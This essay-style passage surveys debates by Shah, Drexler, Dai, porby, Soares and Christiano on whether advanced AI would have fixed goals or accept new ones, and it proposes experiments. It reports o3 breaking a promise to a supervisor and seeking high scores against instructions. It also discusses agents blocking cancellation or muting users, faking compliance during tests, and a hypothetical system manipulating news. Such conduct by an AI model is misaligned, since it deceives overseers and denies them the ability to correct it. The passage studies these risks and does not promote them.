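The assistant in the earlier example would be more likely to finish a task if it muted its user's messages, so a literal reading of the request favours muting them. In Shah's proposal, the system knows that people don't want it to stop them from setting a new goal, so it leaves the messages on even though the user might cancel the task.

Shah suggests that such a system could infer and follow human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values. For example, a house guest can tell that locking the host out of the kitchen is unacceptable without knowing what the host wants from life.

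In a 2019 report, Drexler suggests that this knowledge could come from a model trained to predict which actions people approve of. Developers could train it on news, fiction, advice columns, court records and works of moral philosophy, and invite the public to invent cases that it gets wrong. He expects this to be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but perhaps intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

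Language models now have much of this knowledge, and researchers can test separately whether they act on it. In one case, the late version of o3 broke its promise to a supervisor just after recalling that OpenAI's leadership would treat breaking it as a failure.

### The same design described as one goal

Shah points out that one could also describe the design as a system with the single goal of following people's orders without doing anything they would reliably judge to be crazy. Such a redescription is always possible, as it was for the corridor policy once the goal became part of the state. One reader observed that even a screwdriver maximises the transmission of whatever turning force a person applies to it, and Shah agreed.

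Shah rejects building advanced AI by making a component that can maximise any function and separately trying to write down the right one. A small mistake in the function could then be disastrous.

Suppose a delivery system scores possible plans and acts on the one with the highest score. Each plan it considers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a terrible one that the scorer wrongly gives the top score. If the system searches 100 plans, it has about a 10% chance of finding such a plan and acting on it. If it searches 10,000, it almost certainly will. A system that has learned to produce the kinds of plans people ordinarily use would rarely propose a terrible one, so scoring errors would matter less.

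Shah hopes for systems in which good behaviour is part of how they reason, so that it makes no sense to ask what happens if the utility function is slightly wrong. Whether a trained network works like this depends on what it computes, so it can't be determined from a formula that only describes the network's behaviour.

Some designs fall in between, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for AI that tries to satisfy a person's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. Shah thinks such a system pursues a goal, but one that comes from someone else. If it misreads the evidence about that person's preferences, it will learn a different goal, which could be catastrophic.

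### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied that goal-directed agents have advantages that would be hard for the alternatives to match. Dai was roughly equally pessimistic about both approaches.

Researchers already have theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them prove that a design is safe. Dai doubted that a comparable theory of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, exists. Shah answered that there was probably no time for a formal solution and that an adequate informal one would very likely do. When Dai added that theory also prevents confusion in informal thinking, Shah strongly agreed and called the lack of theory the biggest drawback of the alternatives to goal-directed agents.

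Dai also argued that goal-directed agents are efficient from the start, whereas an alternative has to be both safe and efficient. Competition might push developers to make the alternatives more and more like goal-directed agents. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and that developers might be persuaded of this. He still considered the objection significant.

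The remaining objection is that the people who give the instructions can be manipulated, fail to cooperate or gradually adopt worse values, and a system that keeps taking new goals from them inherits those problems. Shah replied that a fixed goal also has to come from people. Dai suggested that it could come from idealised people, roughly humans who had reflected much better on what they want. Real people could tell a goal-conditioned system to defer to these idealised people, but someone might corrupt the real people before that became possible. Shah conceded that a goal-directed AI could solve this problem and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could.

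Dai's last objection therefore treats an AI's persistence in its goal as an advantage, though this is what most worries people about fixed goals. Such persistence protects people from their own later mistakes if the goal is right, but prevents them from correcting the AI if the goal is wrong. Experiments can't show which risk is worse in general, but they can show how easily a system influences its users, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users.

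### Drexler's argument from bounded tasks

Another of Shah's alternatives is Drexler's system of AI services. Shah imagines a planner that has an hour to produce a plan, and a second system that has an hour to carry out the next step and leave instructions for the step after that.

Drexler starts his case by distinguishing a training process that uses reward from the agent it produces. Training often pools the experience of many copies, so no copy learns only from its own rewards, and some exploratory actions lower the reward of the copy that takes them. The distinction is conceptual, so it can't rule out training producing an agent that seeks reward.

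Drexler gives an example of a system that would be dangerous anyway. Its objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, and it can read and write on the internet. It could bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

The second part of his case concerns goals, and it has four steps:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds.
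2. A superintelligent system can therefore serve a goal with limits on its scope and duration.
3. Survival, resources and other instrumental aims are worth pursuing for goals without such limits. For a bounded task they waste effort.
4. People can get broad services by combining bounded tasks.

The first step is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and the second follows from it. The third depends on the task. A detour to gain power can still pay off when the direct route will probably fail, as in the delivery robot example. Drexler also recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. A narrow subject is therefore not enough to make a goal bounded, and the system also needs limits on time and resources and a standard lower than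 "best possible".

The fourth step is an engineering claim. Drexler supports it by dividing the work of providing services into jobs that each have an end, such as consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, monitoring quality and installing upgrades. He says it is hard to identify bounded human goals that some other arrangement would serve better. But only experience with large projects can show how much dividing the work this way reduces performance.

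Drexler accepts that the economy as a whole would still tend to preserve useful AI systems, improve them and give them more resources. He compares this to an ecosystem, which can grow without a will directing it. But selection between systems can also change the individual systems. For example, population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' work spread a behavior that each agent's own objective did not reward.

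### Capabilities applied to tasks

In November 2025, Drexler added an argument about the different origins of organisms and AI systems in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to preserve themselves leave no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else organisms do. Developers select network weights, designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival.

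Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. The system can reason about goals and pursue them, but *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of Drexler's recent essays, treats these abilities as "capabilities applied to tasks". Having them does not give the system a long-term goal that organises everything else it does. For instance, training a system to win a game does not by itself teach it to want to play.

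The philosopher Boudry draws a similar distinction in *What Does AI Want?* between an animal's drives, which stay the same in every context, and an AI system's targets, which are narrow and depend on the context.

Drexler warns that language models learn from text by people who value their survival and seek power, and can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning or design choices can also create persistent goals. He calls this "contingent agency" because it results from particular conditions that developers can change. He worries more that companies will select systems for pleasing people, and that this will harm human judgement and values.

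The comparison with evolution concerns what to expect by default. It is strongest as a reason to doubt that a model would have an inborn drive to survive, which is only one kind of persistent goal. Training rewards a model for scoring well, not for surviving. A network could therefore learn to pursue high scores regardless of its instructions, and the late versions of o3 showed a tendency to do this in some tests.

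In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version says explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that arguments about instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold. It also argues that the burdens of proof are unequal, because someone who thinks capable AI is inherently dangerous has to show that dangerous agency appears in every sufficiently capable system, while Drexler needs only one kind of design that avoids it.

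One safe design would refute the claim that danger is inevitable, but it would not refute the weaker claim, which a critic can still make, that ordinary training methods usually produce persistent goals. Developers may also want a different design. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about what happens in circumstances where people would want agents.

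### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous writer porby set out a more formal version of the idea in a 2023 online post, *FAQ*. To be "goal agnostic", a system must first have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, only preferences about which output should follow which input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

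The second condition is needed because of cases like a machine with a switch that makes it act either as InertBot, which does nothing, or as DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, since what it pursues depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is disastrous.

A system is therefore not goal agnostic just because it takes its goal from outside. porby explicitly excludes an optimiser whose user can swap its goal for any other, and a vastly more capable version of the robot-arm policy would be roughly that. The main candidates for goal agnosticism are language models trained to predict varied text. Each prompt acts as a different setting, and very few of the enormous number of possible settings produce anything like DevilBot.

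#### Why prediction might make preferences conditional

Suppose a network learns to predict two players, one who plays chess and one who plays antichess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If a preference for winning at chess affects the network's predictions in an antichess game, the network predicts badly, and training weakens the preference in that context. Each preference comes to depend on which game is in the network's input.

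As the data expands to include more players, more games and every other kind of text, fewer preferences could fit all of it. For the same reason, a robot learns to use its instructions when it is trained on different tasks in the same scene.

The pressure has the same gap, because nothing weakens a preference for winning at chess if all the games in the data are chess. porby accepts that a perfect predictor of one particular human would not be goal agnostic, because it would reproduce that person's preferences.

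Language models' initial training in text prediction provides another safeguard. A model predicts the next word of an existing document and then receives the real word, whatever it predicted. Distorting a prediction can't make later words easier to predict, so it only lowers the model's score. If reinforcement learning instead rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, a model might learn to sacrifice one prediction to make later ones easier, much as the assistant used an extra step to obtain easier requests.

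porby suspected that the chat training of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had already moved them slightly away from the ideal, because it built in some values of a helpful assistant that no longer depended on the prompt. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, so the argument covers a smaller part of how they now train agents. In 2023, porby put the chance that roughly goal-agnostic designs could give people useful, strongly superhuman capabilities at about 70%.

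A goal-agnostic system could still do great harm if someone asked it to. One reader suggested that a powerful system that has no preferences might also cause an accident because it doesn't check the consequences of its actions. porby agreed and classed this as accidental misuse. This possibility shows why Shah's proposal asks for a system that takes care as well as one that lacks preferences.

### Keeping the goal outside the planner

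An agent that makes tea needs a goal (a cup of tea), knowledge of its situation (where the kettle is), a way to plan and a way to act. These can belong to different systems. For example, Google Maps plans a route, but the driver chooses the destination and drives. Similarly, an AI planner could take a goal and a description of the situation and return a plan, and people or other programs would decide whether to use it.

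In Drexler's proposal for organising large projects, several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose between the plans, with AI advice. Other systems carry out steps with limited authority and budgets, and still others monitor the results. The plan includes arrangements for its own revision, so correction is part of the work rather than an obstacle to it. Drexler stresses that the scheme divides roles without limiting how capable the system in each role can be.

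Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that dividing AI into separate services solves the problem. He replied to Drexler that either the services lack the core of intelligence and achieve too little, or one of them has so much general intelligence that aligning it is as hard as aligning AI in general.

Even supporters of the approach acknowledge that a strong general planner might develop hidden goals during training. Researchers could partly test for this by giving a planner pairs of problems that differ only in whether the best plan leads to more use of the planner. If its advice changed, it would be pursuing a goal that its user had not given it.

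### Do long tasks require wanting?

In 2023 Soares argued that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He used "want" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards that outcome whatever obstacles it meets. The argument runs as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world involve too many surprises for anyone to plan them fully in advance.
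2. To succeed, a system must therefore keep responding to surprises in ways that lead back to its target.
3. Doing so is wanting, in the behavioural sense.

A research project of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, illustrates the first premise. A complete plan made in advance would have to cover 3²⁰ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. A researcher who looks at each result before choosing the next experiment makes only 20 choices.

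The third premise is a definition. Soares added the claim that a system trained to achieve X must want something, but not necessarily X.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system might be very good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for AI risk. Asking it about Y instead would test this. If its answers about Y are equally good, it may just be skilled at working out which actions lead to which results.

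The four agents that beat Minecraft illustrate the difference. They kept returning to the task however often they died, so they wanted to kill the dragon in Soares's sense. But the goal came from one instruction. Christiano's test is whether they would have kept hunting the dragon after being told to build a house. An agent that would switch immediately was persistently pursuing a supplied goal, as a good goal-conditioned policy should.

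Christiano argued that people who move from the first kind of wanting to the second are using one word for two things. Arguments about AI risk assume that people can't control or test what a system wants. But if wanting means only pursuing what the prompt asks for, people can change what the system wants by changing the prompt.

One commenter made the related point that people can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the question, because Soares asked whether a system can do difficult things without wanting anything at all, and a person who makes such a plan still wants something, even if it isn't the world's destruction. This reading of Soares is fair, but on that reading his first three premises give no reason to expect a system to have a goal that persists when its instructions change, and he needs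 the further claim about training to support that.

Christiano expected that a system with high reward across many different contexts would be particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He thought this tendency grows with general competence and has no special connection with long tasks. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 fits this expectation, though Soares could also cite it as a case of a system wanting something other than the intended target.

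Another participant suggested that even long projects might not need training on long-term results. For a six-month project, a person could review each hour of the agent's work and rate how promising it looked. The agent would learn to take actions that look good to the reviewer, and would have less reason to pursue the final outcome. It might also perform worse, and the participants disagreed about how much worse.

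### Would advanced AI have fixed goals?

Participants in these debates mostly accept that an advanced system could take its tasks from a user, but they disagree about whether it would also have a fixed goal of its own. They have discussed three ways it could come to have one, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

Part of the dispute is conceptual, because a system can be coherent without having preferences about the world. porby notes that a system that works towards one outcome after one prompt and the opposite outcome after another may look inconsistent to someone who assumes it has such preferences. If its preferences concern only how outputs should follow inputs, it is fully consistent.

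Competition could push companies to build AI with fixed goals if such systems were profitable. A trading company might prefer an AI that pursues profit indefinitely to one that waits for instructions. porby replies that a strong optimiser with a badly specified goal is often useless as well as dangerous, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid it. That incentive may be missing when the harm falls on other people, as with undetected insider trading. Market behaviour will provide better evidence on this than laboratory tests.

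Some critics argue that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to do what people want from advanced AI. Each hard task that a steerable system completes is evidence against this claim, though critics can always reply that the tasks so far have not been hard enough.

The third route is training itself, where experiments can help most.

| Premise | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
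|---|---|---|
| Common sense makes a policy accept a new goal (Shah) | Cancel tasks of various lengths, and give the agent a way to block the cancellation | It blocks the cancellation more often when it has more work to lose |
| Training on bounded tasks leaves no end that outlasts them (Drexler) | Supply many unrelated goals and look for actions that hinder all of them | The actions serve the same end each time |
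| Broad prediction makes preferences conditional (porby) | Try many prompts in situations unlike the training data | The system favours one outcome whatever the prompt |
| Learning long tasks creates ends beyond the supplied goal (Soares's further claim) | Train similar agents on short and long tasks, then change their goals | Both groups switch equally readily and show no shared end |

If a single model failed one of these tests, that would refute only a universal version of the premise. A pass would also be weak evidence if the model recognised the test, or if its goal gave it a reason to comply temporarily. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing a model's beliefs reduces the problem of recognition. Temporary compliance is harder to address, because an agent that expects to lose its goal by resisting may accept every new instruction during testing.
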